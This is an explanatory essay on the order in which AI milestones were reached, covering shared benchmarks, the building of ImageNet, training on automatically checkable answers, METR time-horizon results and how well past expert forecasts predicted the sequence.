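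The available computers probably determined, to within a few years, when dictation became practical. The tests had more influence on which method people used. IBM and the Bakers had chosen statistical methods before the competitions began, but John Makhoul of BBN recalled that linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering". According to the National Research Council, once the results were public, every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, which soon reached products. The council adds that this may have narrowed the range of approaches.

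Dictation reached its milestone one month after chess and more than thirteen years before quiz questions. Without shared tests, it could have arrived ten years later and still kept its place in the table. Starting the tests in 1971 might have moved it ahead of chess. To pass checkers as well, it would have had to arrive almost three years earlier, in 1994, when desktop computers were probably still too slow.

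In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft made a cleaner comparison of methods for transcribing telephone calls. Using the same 309 hours of recordings, they trained a standard hidden Markov model and one that used a neural network with many layers. On the same test, the standard model got 27.4% of words wrong and the other got 18.5% wrong. Sharing a test made the improvement very hard to dismiss, though it didn't cause it.

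### How tests helped deep learning

The competitions spread from speech to other subfields. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* traces benchmarks to the late 1950s and says they declined in the 1970s before becoming popular in the late 1980s. Around then, graduate student David Aha put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes as part of the shift towards ranking methods on shared data.

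Koch and Peterson argue that this prepared the field for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Researchers in the old schools could not settle their disputes because they disagreed about what a good theory of intelligence should look like. With test scores, researchers no longer needed to agree on that. AlexNet was much like LeCun's 1989 network scaled up to 60 million weights, but it won a contest that computer vision researchers already took seriously. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to embrace deep learning, because deep learning carried so much stigma.

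If he is right, the tests sped up all seven milestones that relied on neural networks, but did not move any of them ahead of any of the four reached by other methods.

Koch and Peterson also think that the tests narrowed AI research. They searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms associated with five approaches. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while the number on the other approaches stayed roughly level and so became a smaller share of a fast-growing total. Koch and Peterson suggest that when publication depends on beating the best score, the safest choice is to make a small improvement to the method that already holds it.

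But benchmarks had been important since the late 1980s, and for about 25 years several methods rose and fell in popularity. Decision trees, which classify examples through a series of simple questions, were popular early on. In the 1990s they were overtaken by support vector machines, which separate two groups of examples by the widest possible gap. So benchmarks narrowed the field only once one method, neural networks, could keep improving with more data and computing power. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes benchmarks and neural networks as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the networks were so hard to understand that it became difficult to judge them any other way.

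*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats the finding that other approaches faded, but it takes this from Koch's work, so it adds no independent evidence.

### The benchmark lottery

A test can settle a dispute only if people accept the choice of test. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) examined how much the winner depends on that choice. They ranked more than 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark that averages eight language tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners. For the top three or top five models, almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed.

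Averaging also favours models that perform evenly across tasks. A model that scores 95 on seven tasks and 20 on the eighth averages 85.6, so it ranks below one that scores 88 on all eight, even though it would be the better choice for someone who needed only the first seven.

Dehghani and colleagues argue that a method has to suit the accepted tests before it attracts the people who improve it further. A small early advantage on an arbitrary set of tasks could therefore grow into a large real one. Their experiment doesn't show this directly. Most of the models were versions of the transformer, so many of the differences were probably small enough for a change of tasks to reverse. AlexNet's lead was much larger. *Position* (2026) makes a related criticism of small gains, noting that using different random numbers in training can change a result by more than the improvement a paper reports.

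Machine translation shows how a score can favour one method. The standard score, BLEU, counts how many short phrases in a program's output also appear in a human translation. Saphra and colleagues describe a 2005 warning that BLEU might favour programs that translate phrase by phrase. Neural networks replaced those programs anyway, so BLEU could at most have delayed the switch.

Shared tests may have a larger effect on the order by favouring some whole problems over others. A laboratory can send copies of the same recordings or photographs to every team, but it can't send every team the same kitchen to test robots in. A recording of a kitchen is a poor substitute, because what a robot sees next depends on what it does. Speech recognition had regular shared tests by the late 1980s. Robotics had contests too, but they required travel, machines and repairs, and simulated houses became a realistic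 alternative only much later.

### Has research become narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked at topics instead of methods. They identified the AI papers among 1.84 million articles posted to a large public archive up to August 2020. In the first half of 2020, AI made up 20% of the archive. They then used a program to sort the words of the AI papers into topics, and measured how varied the topics were.

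One of their measures, Rao–Stirling diversity, takes every pair of topics, multiplies their shares of the research by how different they are, and adds up the results:

diversity = Σ *pᵢ* × *pⱼ* × *dᵢⱼ*.

Here *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the shares of topics *i* and *j*, and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them, which is larger when the two rarely appear in the same paper. If two topics are completely different (distance 1), an even split gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, counting the pair in both directions, and a 90–10 split gives 0.18. If the topics are similar (distance 0.2), an even split gives only 0.1.

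By this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. A simpler measure of how evenly papers were spread over topics showed the same pattern. Another measure, which added up the distances between topics regardless of how many papers each topic had, rose and levelled off earlier. The results were broadly similar when Klinger and colleagues changed how they identified papers and topics, though in some versions diversity declined at the end.

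So the number of methods in serious use could fall while the range of topics grew, as people applied neural networks to more subjects. Koch and Peterson's findings are compatible with this. They found that the variety of research topics stopped growing during the first years of deep learning but did not shrink overall.

Company research was less varied than other research on every measure, in repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group. It concentrated on language, vision, advertising and the computing needed for large networks, and included less work on health and older AI techniques. The difference is less certain for individual organizations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them between 2018 and 2020, adjusting for how much each published. Companies were narrower in all 12 estimates using the two measures that account for topic shares, but only three estimates were more than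 twice their standard error. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organizations, along with Google and Microsoft. Companies may also keep applied work secret, which would make their published research look narrower than it is.

These data end before ChatGPT's release. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015, research using deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output in each of the health, life, physical and social sciences. Research using linear and logistic regression, older methods for estimating how strongly one thing is associated with another, has stagnated or grown more slowly than the total.

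### One system, many problems

Until about 2018, researchers usually built separate programs for translating, summarizing and answering questions, and trained each on its own examples. A large language model can do all three after learning to predict text. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which combined parts of language, vision and speech in a single network trained on text, images and sound.

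When a company improves a model that combines language with other abilities, it can make progress in several subfields at once, so the boundaries between subfields are less useful for predicting which problem will be solved next. The single capability scale of Ho and colleagues and GPT-6 Astra's results on simulated household chores both support this. The old order still matters, because the companies that took on the combined problem started with language and added other abilities to it, whereas Brooks had expected seeing and moving to come first, with reasoning built on top.

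The new divisions may follow methods instead of problems. In 2013, LeCun, Bengio and others founded a conference for deep learning, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025). If nearly everyone works on one method, problems that it doesn't suit could be solved later.

Translation between less common languages may be an example. Saphra and colleagues say that it is still impossible for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, largely because there is too little text to learn from. But writing dictionaries and grammar rules by hand for thousands of languages would also take enormous work, so more variety in methods might not have solved the problem sooner.

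Mathematics is evidence against the worry. Formal proof looked like a natural problem for symbolic AI, and the DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad still wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer could check. The models that reached gold-medal standard in 2025 wrote theirs in ordinary English. These language models succeeded after companies had invested heavily in the method, even though it had seemed badly suited to exact reasoning.

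Koch and Peterson's count also suggests that problems that depend on approaches other than neural networks may have been overtaken without being delayed. Those approaches kept producing about as many papers a year as before 2013, while problems that suited neural networks progressed much faster. None of the twelve milestones is a clear example, not even household chores, the obvious candidate, because the best household robots now use neural networks too. The most likely examples are problems that have no famous test, which a list of milestones would leave out.

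## Training data and answers that can be checked

A problem with no agreed test is easy to overlook and hard to train a neural network on, because training needs some measure of how wrong the network was. People can supply that measure by collecting examples with the right answers attached, such as labelled photographs. They can also let the network make its own attempts and score the results, for example by using the rules of chess to determine who won a game.

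Text is convenient training data because the correct answer is always the next word in the passage. Training software hides that word, has the network predict it, and compares the prediction with the original. People had put enough text online for their own reasons that OpenAI could train GPT-3 without paying anyone to label it. Hardly anyone had recorded their hand movements while folding towels. What people happened to upload may partly explain why AI systems could write fluently before they could do household chores.

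### Algorithms or datasets

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016) that AI had lacked data more than ideas. For each of six well-known advances, he counted how many years earlier the main algorithm had been published and the main dataset had become available.

| Advance, as he dated it | Algorithm | Years since algorithm | Dataset | Years since dataset |
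|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, speech recognition | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| 1997, chess | NegaScout, a search method | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005, Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical translation | 17 | Text from Google's web and news pages | 0 |
| 2011, *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
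| 2014, naming objects | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| 2015, 29 Atari video games | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross concluded that useful algorithms often go unused in old papers until a good enough dataset exists, and that prioritizing datasets might bring breakthroughs ten times sooner. In 2016, he thought existing methods and machines might be enough to write long creative works or pass exams within a few years. Programs were passing exams by 2023, but they used far more computing power and the transformer, which had not been published when he wrote.

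Six cases are few, and he knew how each had turned out when he chose it. He also dated algorithms and datasets by different rules. He dated five of the six algorithms from their original publication, although the programs that succeeded used later variants. But he dated Watson's documents from their latest update, a year before the contest. Counting from Wikipedia's start in 2001 would make that delay ten years. Similarly, dating the 2014 photograph program's algorithm by its newer ingredients would make its delay about two years, because it used dropout, which was two years old.

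The table's 3-year delay for speech is wrong. In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) compared the best programs with human listeners. On spontaneous telephone conversations, a leading program got 43% of words wrong and human transcribers about 4%. Even on newspaper sentences read aloud, programs usually made several times as many errors as people. Researchers had Switchboard, a public collection of telephone calls, by 1992, and a Microsoft program matched professional transcribers 24 years later, in 2016, though Microsoft also trained it on later recordings. Changing the delay from 3 years to 24 raises the table's average for datasets from 2.7 years to 6.2.

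Deep Blue owed more to its chips than to records of past games, and IBM had made the final version of those chips just before the match. By Wissner-Gross's reasoning, in which the newest ingredient is the limiting one, hardware was the limiting factor in chess. He compared only algorithms and datasets, so he could not have found this. People also tend to build a dataset when they think a problem is nearly solvable, which would make the data recent even if a lack of data had never held researchers back.

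Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* makes a similar argument about language models. It links four breakthroughs to four sources of training data: ImageNet's labels, text from the web, people's ratings of answers, and automatic checks. The argument has the same weakness, because each breakthrough also needed more computing power than the one before. But we know a lot about how ImageNet's data came to exist, including who nearly prevented it.

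### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li began thinking about a large collection of labelled photographs in 2006, as a new professor at the University of Illinois, and started the project the following year at Princeton. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with "dog" under "canine" and "canine" under "mammal". Search engines could find candidate pictures for each noun, but people had to remove the wrong ones.

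Slides by the ImageNet team estimate how long this would take. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each, three people checking every picture and a speed of two pictures a second, the work comes to

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds,

or 19 years for one person who never sleeps. At 2,000 working hours a year it is 83 years. Li had thought of paying undergraduates $10 an hour, which would have cost about $1.7 million.

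The team then tried letting vision programs choose the pictures, but dropped the idea because the dataset could only be as good as the programs of the day. A graduate student told Li about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pennies. Between 2008 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked more than 160 million candidate pictures. At two checks a second, checking each picture three times would take about 67,000 hours and cost about $130,000 at $2 an hour, a common rate on the site at the time. Real workers were surely slower, so the bill may have been several times higher.

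Fei-Fei Li applied for federal grants for ImageNet and won none. According to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, Kai Li, a senior computer scientist there, championed the project when few others did. His student Jia Deng led much of the work. Deng (2009) presented a first version with 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. The conference offered it a poster but no talk. Some researchers asked why anyone would want thousands of categories when programs could not recognize one object well.

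The yearly ImageNet contest began in 2010 with 1,000 categories, while the leading European contest had 20. More than fifty institutions took part in its first five years (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). AlexNet won the third contest, in 2012.

ImageNet made photo recognition solvable. A few people built it for less than the price of one supercomputer, after the usual funders had turned them down. A richer sponsor might have built it around 2002, when image search already existed, but would have had to pay more for labelling. Graphics chips weren't ready then, so an earlier ImageNet would probably have brought the solution forward by only a few years.

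Giving up could have had a larger effect. If image recognition had been delayed by just over thirteen months, Go would have been solved first. But AlphaGo also used convolutional networks, which people took seriously in large part because of their success on ImageNet, so Go might have been delayed too.

### Learning from a score

The Atari "dataset" in Wissner-Gross's table was a set of games that kept score. The program produced its own examples by playing, and training made it more likely to repeat whatever had earned points, a method called reinforcement learning. When the score comes from an automatic check of the answer, researchers call it a verifiable reward.

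Suppose the exercise is to write a program that finds the second-largest number in a list, counting repeated numbers once. In the two tests, the list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 5, 5, 4 should give 4.

1. A language model writes eight programs. It chooses its words partly at random, so the programs differ.
2. A computer runs all eight on both tests. Two programs pass. The other six sort the list from largest to smallest and take the second number, which wrongly gives 5 for the second list.
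3. The two that pass score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.25.
4. The training software subtracts the average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for each program that passed and −0.25 for each one that failed.
5. It then shifts the model's weights so that the choices in the passing programs become more likely and those in the failing programs less likely, in proportion to these numbers.
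6. It repeats all this on many other exercises.

This is a simplified form of the method DeepSeek published for R1. The model can learn without being shown a correct program, but the tests have to be good. Without the second list, all eight programs would have scored 1, so every difference from the average would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing.

When a model is trained by checking eight attempts at each problem, it learns nothing from a problem if all eight fail. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while a model that succeeds one time in a thousand has a 0.8% chance. The method therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve sometimes. This helps explain why it didn't work on programming exercises until models had first learned from text, even though such exercises have been easy to check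 since the 1950s.

Learning from scores is also inefficient. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the program, whereas ordinary text gives the network something to learn from at every word. OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models suggest that raising a mathematics contest score from 20% to 80% takes roughly 10,000 times as much of this training. Companies could make such increases at first because this training began as a tiny share of the total cost. By July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appeared to be using about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for learning from text.

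### Wei's law

Jason Wei, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, turned the importance of checking into a prediction in 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the answers are to verify, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
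- A check takes no more than a few seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as better or worse.

Most benchmarks only mark answers right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging over many questions gives a graded score.

His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. He also says it would be hard for a benchmark to become popular if it failed any of the first four conditions. This leaves almost no popular benchmarks with hard-to-check answers for comparison, so it is difficult to tell whether AI solved the others because they were easy to check. Narayanan's complaint about Moravec's paradox applies here too.

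The table of milestones gives a slightly better comparison. A program can keep score in eight of the twelve rows: the three board games, dictation, quiz questions, photographs, telephone calls and protein shapes. Fluent text, driving, Olympiad proofs and household chores need human judges. If we pair each of the eight with each of the four, the task a program can score was solved first in 30 of the 32 pairs, compared with 16 expected by chance. Other people might sort the rows differently. Training on scores can't explain the whole pattern, because programmers wrote most of what made Chinook and Deep Blue strong and used scores mainly to see which changes worked.

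There are counterexamples in both directions. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking somebody to recover them from the product. A computer can check an answer in a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. Wei's law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so this example doesn't strictly contradict it, but a forecaster has to know which tasks those are. Factoring also fails Wei's fifth condition, since a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was.

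Fluent text, by contrast, is hard to check. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Yet GPT-3 wrote passable news articles five years before any model reached gold-medal level in competition mathematics. It could learn without a checker because it had so many examples to imitate, and Wei's law leaves out this route.

### Results across different kinds of task

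The broadest comparison from 2025 is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* METR is a Californian research organisation that measures AI systems by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. By METR's usual formula, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a 100-minute horizon would succeed at 50% of 100-minute tasks, 35% of 200-minute tasks and 65% of 50-minute tasks.

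| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving, by Tesla's system | Measured differently, from time between failures | About 20 months |

These estimates are noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no record of how long people took, so METR had to estimate it. For one set of mathematics questions, a researcher timed himself.

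Slow progress on self-driving cars fits Wei's argument. Crashes are easy to recognize, but a serious mistake may happen only once in thousands of miles, and nobody can run a million test drives overnight.

Computer use fits less well. In OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks in that row, a model does tasks like changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet, and a program checks the result. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, people succeeded at about 73% of the tasks and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. The same generation of models could do programming work that took people an hour or more. Moravec's paradox may explain part of this gap, since OSWorld's makers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the models did about as badly on the other benchmark, WebArena,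 where they could read a page's underlying text.

The gap had closed by February 2026, when Anthropic reported 72.7% on a corrected version of OSWorld, about the same as people and up from 61.4% the previous September. If horizons double every four months, a horizon 50 times shorter is about two years behind, so the gap closed a little faster than the table implies. Models remained much weaker on the longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0.

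METR points out that nearly all these tests are biased, because researchers prefer benchmarks that are cheap to run and score. Companies can easily train on tasks like that, so real work is probably harder for AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, reports much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks, though performance on them improved at a similar rate. In August 2025, METR researchers looked at code that an AI agent had written for 18 real tasks. The code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing work they reviewed was ready to use without changes.

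Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks, where laboratories can check answers automatically and have deliberately trained their models. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up.

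The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration even though it also consists of code that a program can score. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and laboratories have not focused on training for those conditions. Only a year of the data predates reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. Still, the result suggests that automatic scoring does little to speed progress on a kind of task until a laboratory trains on it.

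Scores from 2026 mostly continue the pattern, but several of the tests have changed. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The earlier score is for 50 problems and the later one for a corrected set of 43, but corrections can explain only a small part of such a large rise.

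OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The measured rate of progress also depends on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the previous set of tasks.

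Within mathematics, problems with easily checked answers seem to have had a head start of only a few months. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 scored almost 80% on a contest that asks only for numerical answers. Freethink cites a score of just 5% for language models on an olympiad held that spring, which asks for full proofs. By July, models had reached gold-medal level on proofs. Proof problems are also harder, so ease of checking explains only part of the earlier gap in scores.

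AI still lags at household chores and open-ended research. It is easy to judge whether a bed is made, but a robot takes minutes over each attempt, and someone has to unmake the bed before the next one. Simulated houses remove most of that time and work, yet the second-place system in the BEHAVIOR Challenge still failed most of its runs.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results, though two cases are limited evidence. Research has gone better in mathematics, where a program can check any proof written in a suitable formal language. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with such proofs, and warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the others could contain errors.

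### Why programming came early

Companies worked on programming partly because its answers could be checked well, but also because customers pay for coding tools and better tools speed up the companies' own research.

AI programming got its start from existing code examples and paying customers, before large-scale training on automatic checks. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's public code, put its Copilot assistant on general sale in June 2022, more than two years before OpenAI released o1. Copilot used an OpenAI model that had learned from public code.

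But demand does not explain the progress in mathematics. Few people pay for solutions to contest problems, yet one set of contest questions had among the shortest doubling times in METR's comparison, about three months. Laboratories also have not done equally well at everything that pays. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that benchmarks barely cover the skills they need. It may take years to find out whether a manager made the right decision.

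Sales are harder to separate from the laboratories' own needs, because the same coding skills serve both. WeirdML's tasks ask a model to write machine-learning code for unusual data, which is closer to a laboratory's research than to most customers' software. If laboratories had trained models mainly to speed up their own research, progress on WeirdML should have accelerated, but Epoch AI found no sign that it did. This is weak evidence, because the test's restrictions make it unlike real research. Sales seem to better explain how much companies have spent on programming, while the ability to check answers seems to better explain why that spending worked so well.

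### Paying for a check

A way to check answers can be part of a problem or something people add to it. Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own tests from a competition problem that a trainer can check only with the official answer. When tests come with the task, a model can keep trying until it passes them, even after training. An answer key helps only during training, and the model then has to apply what it learned to problems whose answers nobody has.

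Developers can pay for both kinds of check. Wei's examples are answer keys and test cases, which people can write in advance, and ImageNet's labels were in effect an answer key for photographs. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on practice environments, such as copies of office software in which a program can check each action. That spending may help explain why the gap on OSWorld closed so quickly, if part of the money went to computer use.

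Money helps much less when it takes a long time to check an answer. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. More money could recruit more volunteers, but the study would take just as long. Money also can't easily change factoring so that a near miss earns partial credit. These limits are part of the problems themselves, at least until someone finds a quick measurement that reliably predicts the slow result.

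The rules of a board game provide a way to check a program's play, because they determine who won. For photographs and speech, researchers could pay people a modest amount to label the images and transcribe the recordings. Checking household chores costs much more. If 1,000 robots each make a bed every ten minutes, with the bed unmade between attempts, they produce 144,000 scored attempts a day. A data centre with 10,000 processors can score that many programs in under three minutes if each test takes ten seconds. A funder who wanted chores solved before Olympiad mathematics would have had to pay for hundreds of times as many robots, or for a simulated house realistic enough to replace them.

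## Forecasts of the order, compared with what happened

In 2016, AI researchers expected that a robot would fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within about six years, and that a program would match the best students in a university mathematics contest in about 34 years. The mathematics came first, in 2025, and no robot has clearly matched a shop assistant at folding laundry.

Correct forecasts would support the view that the order is fixed, but not conclusively, because researchers can make their own forecasts come true by starting with whatever they think is nearly solvable. Wrong forecasts wouldn't refute that view, because there may have been an order that nobody could see yet.

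### Three early forecasts

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | EQP proved an old conjecture in 1996, though people had posed it |
| A computer will write music that critics find beautiful | In 1997 an audience in Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program for Bach |
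| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | Still not true |

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. All four predictions had the same deadline, so they didn't give an order. Simon and Newell thought programs with good heuristics (rules of thumb that cut down the possibilities a program has to try) would soon handle any problem that people solve by thinking. Chess, proofs and music should then have been about equally near. That was roughly right, since all three arrived at about the same time, some thirty years late. Other standards would spread the dates out. If a computer only has to finish a proof that people planned, the theorem came in 1976,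 when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map.

In his book *Robot* (1999), Moravec predicted that general-purpose robots would develop in four generations, in order of the computing power they needed. Each would need about thirty times as much as the one before. The first, around 2010, would have about 3,000 MIPS and the mind of a lizard, enough for simple chores. A mouse-like generation would learn from success and failure by 2020, a monkey-like one would rehearse its actions in imagination by 2030, and the last would reason and talk like a person by 2040.

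Hans Moravec expected robots with the intelligence of a lizard to do chores in the first stage of his forecast, and machines to talk and reason in the last. Instead, computers learned to talk and reason before robots could do those chores. Moravec was forecasting the abilities of robots, and he knew that programs without bodies could already reason in a narrow way. But he did not expect programs to gain a broad command of language without first learning to see and move.

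Moravec's forecast dates also depended on how much he thought people would spend. He recalled in 2004 that thirty years earlier he had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which could build a computer as powerful as the brain in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for an effort like the one that went into weapons laboratories, which would take about twenty years. By the mid-1980s he was waiting for a $10,000 computer to become powerful enough, which he expected in 2020 or 2030.

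The forecast for board games was much more accurate. In *Games Solved* (2002), Jaap van den Herik and two colleagues at Maastricht and Alberta called a game "solved" only if somebody had worked out the result of perfect play. They expected awari (an African game played with seeds), checkers and Othello to be solved by 2010. They also thought that by then chess programs would be stronger than the world champion, while programs for full-sized Go would still play like amateurs.

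Van den Herik and his colleagues were right about chess and Go. Researchers solved awari in 2002 and checkers in 2007, but nobody announced a solution to Othello until 2023. The games' sizes follow the same order, with roughly 10¹² positions in awari, 10²¹ in checkers and 10²⁸ in Othello. Size alone would have misled them, though. Go-moku, or five in a row, has about 10¹⁰⁵ positions, yet Victor Allis solved it in the early 1990s, because the first player can make a series of threats that leave the opponent hardly any choice. They therefore also considered how hard it is to decide who wins, which they thought mattered more.

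They had two advantages over Moravec. Games have exact rules, and programs for most of these games already worked by similar kinds of search. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolating from past progress works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, and badly for tasks it cannot do at all. His example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which did not mention programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or making images. To predict new abilities, Erdil would start from how much computation the brain uses for them and what data is available, as he did in his own predicted order.

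### The 2016 survey

The best test so far, with many tasks and many forecasters, is the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey went to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them replied in May and June 2016. Each researcher was asked about four of 32 narrow tasks, chosen at random, so most tasks got between 24 and 52 answers.

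A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Half the researchers gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task would be feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average chance reached 50%.

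| Task | Even chance by | Clear public result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2019 | None |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals, July 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | None |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players, seeing only the screen | 2022 | None |
| Write simple, readable programs in Python | 2024 | Yes, by February 2023 |
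| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | None |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in an American history exam that includes essays, March 2023 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | None |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 paper, November 2025; the best student got 90 |
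| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Disputed |

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked how much less progress there would have been with half as much of various inputs over the previous decade. The median answers were 50% less for cheaper computing and for better algorithms, 40% for data and for funding, and 30% for researchers' effort. The survey did not ask why one task should come before another, and these answers about the pace of progress don't show whether some tasks depend on a given input more than other tasks do.

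The wording of the question could change the predicted order. One task was for AI to beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they had played. Researchers asked for a number of years expected this in 8.5 years and simple Python programs in 10. Those asked for probabilities gave the Python programs a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years and the Go task only a 10% chance.

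### Scoring the forecasts

Levermore (2023) judged that AI had accomplished ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine, so they were almost exactly right about the overall pace.

Levermore then calculated a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the task happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all tasks. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. He used only the answers from researchers who gave years, and he mostly rounded each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%.

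| Forecast | Tasks | Happened | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

The score is 6.80 divided by 32, or 0.21. It gets worse if all the forecast times are multiplied by 1.5 (0.27) or divided by 1.5 (0.29), which again suggests that the pace was about right.

Comparing the researchers' forecasts with randomly shuffled ones tests how well they predicted the order. Their forecasts scored 0.21. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got 0.31, which is worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. The researchers therefore knew something about which tasks would come first, but not much. Giving every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right figure.

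### Counting pairs

A more direct way to score the order is to compare the tasks two at a time and check whether the one with the earlier forecast was solved first. The researchers expected poker, laundry, LEGO and the Putnam contest to be solved in that order. Poker was solved first and the Putnam second. Laundry and LEGO remain unsolved, so they count as later than both.

Four tasks make six pairs. We leave out the pair of laundry and LEGO because we don't know which will come first. Poker came before each of the other three tasks, as predicted, but the Putnam came before both laundry and LEGO, contrary to the prediction. The forecast got three of the five pairs right, or 60%, and guessing would average 50%.

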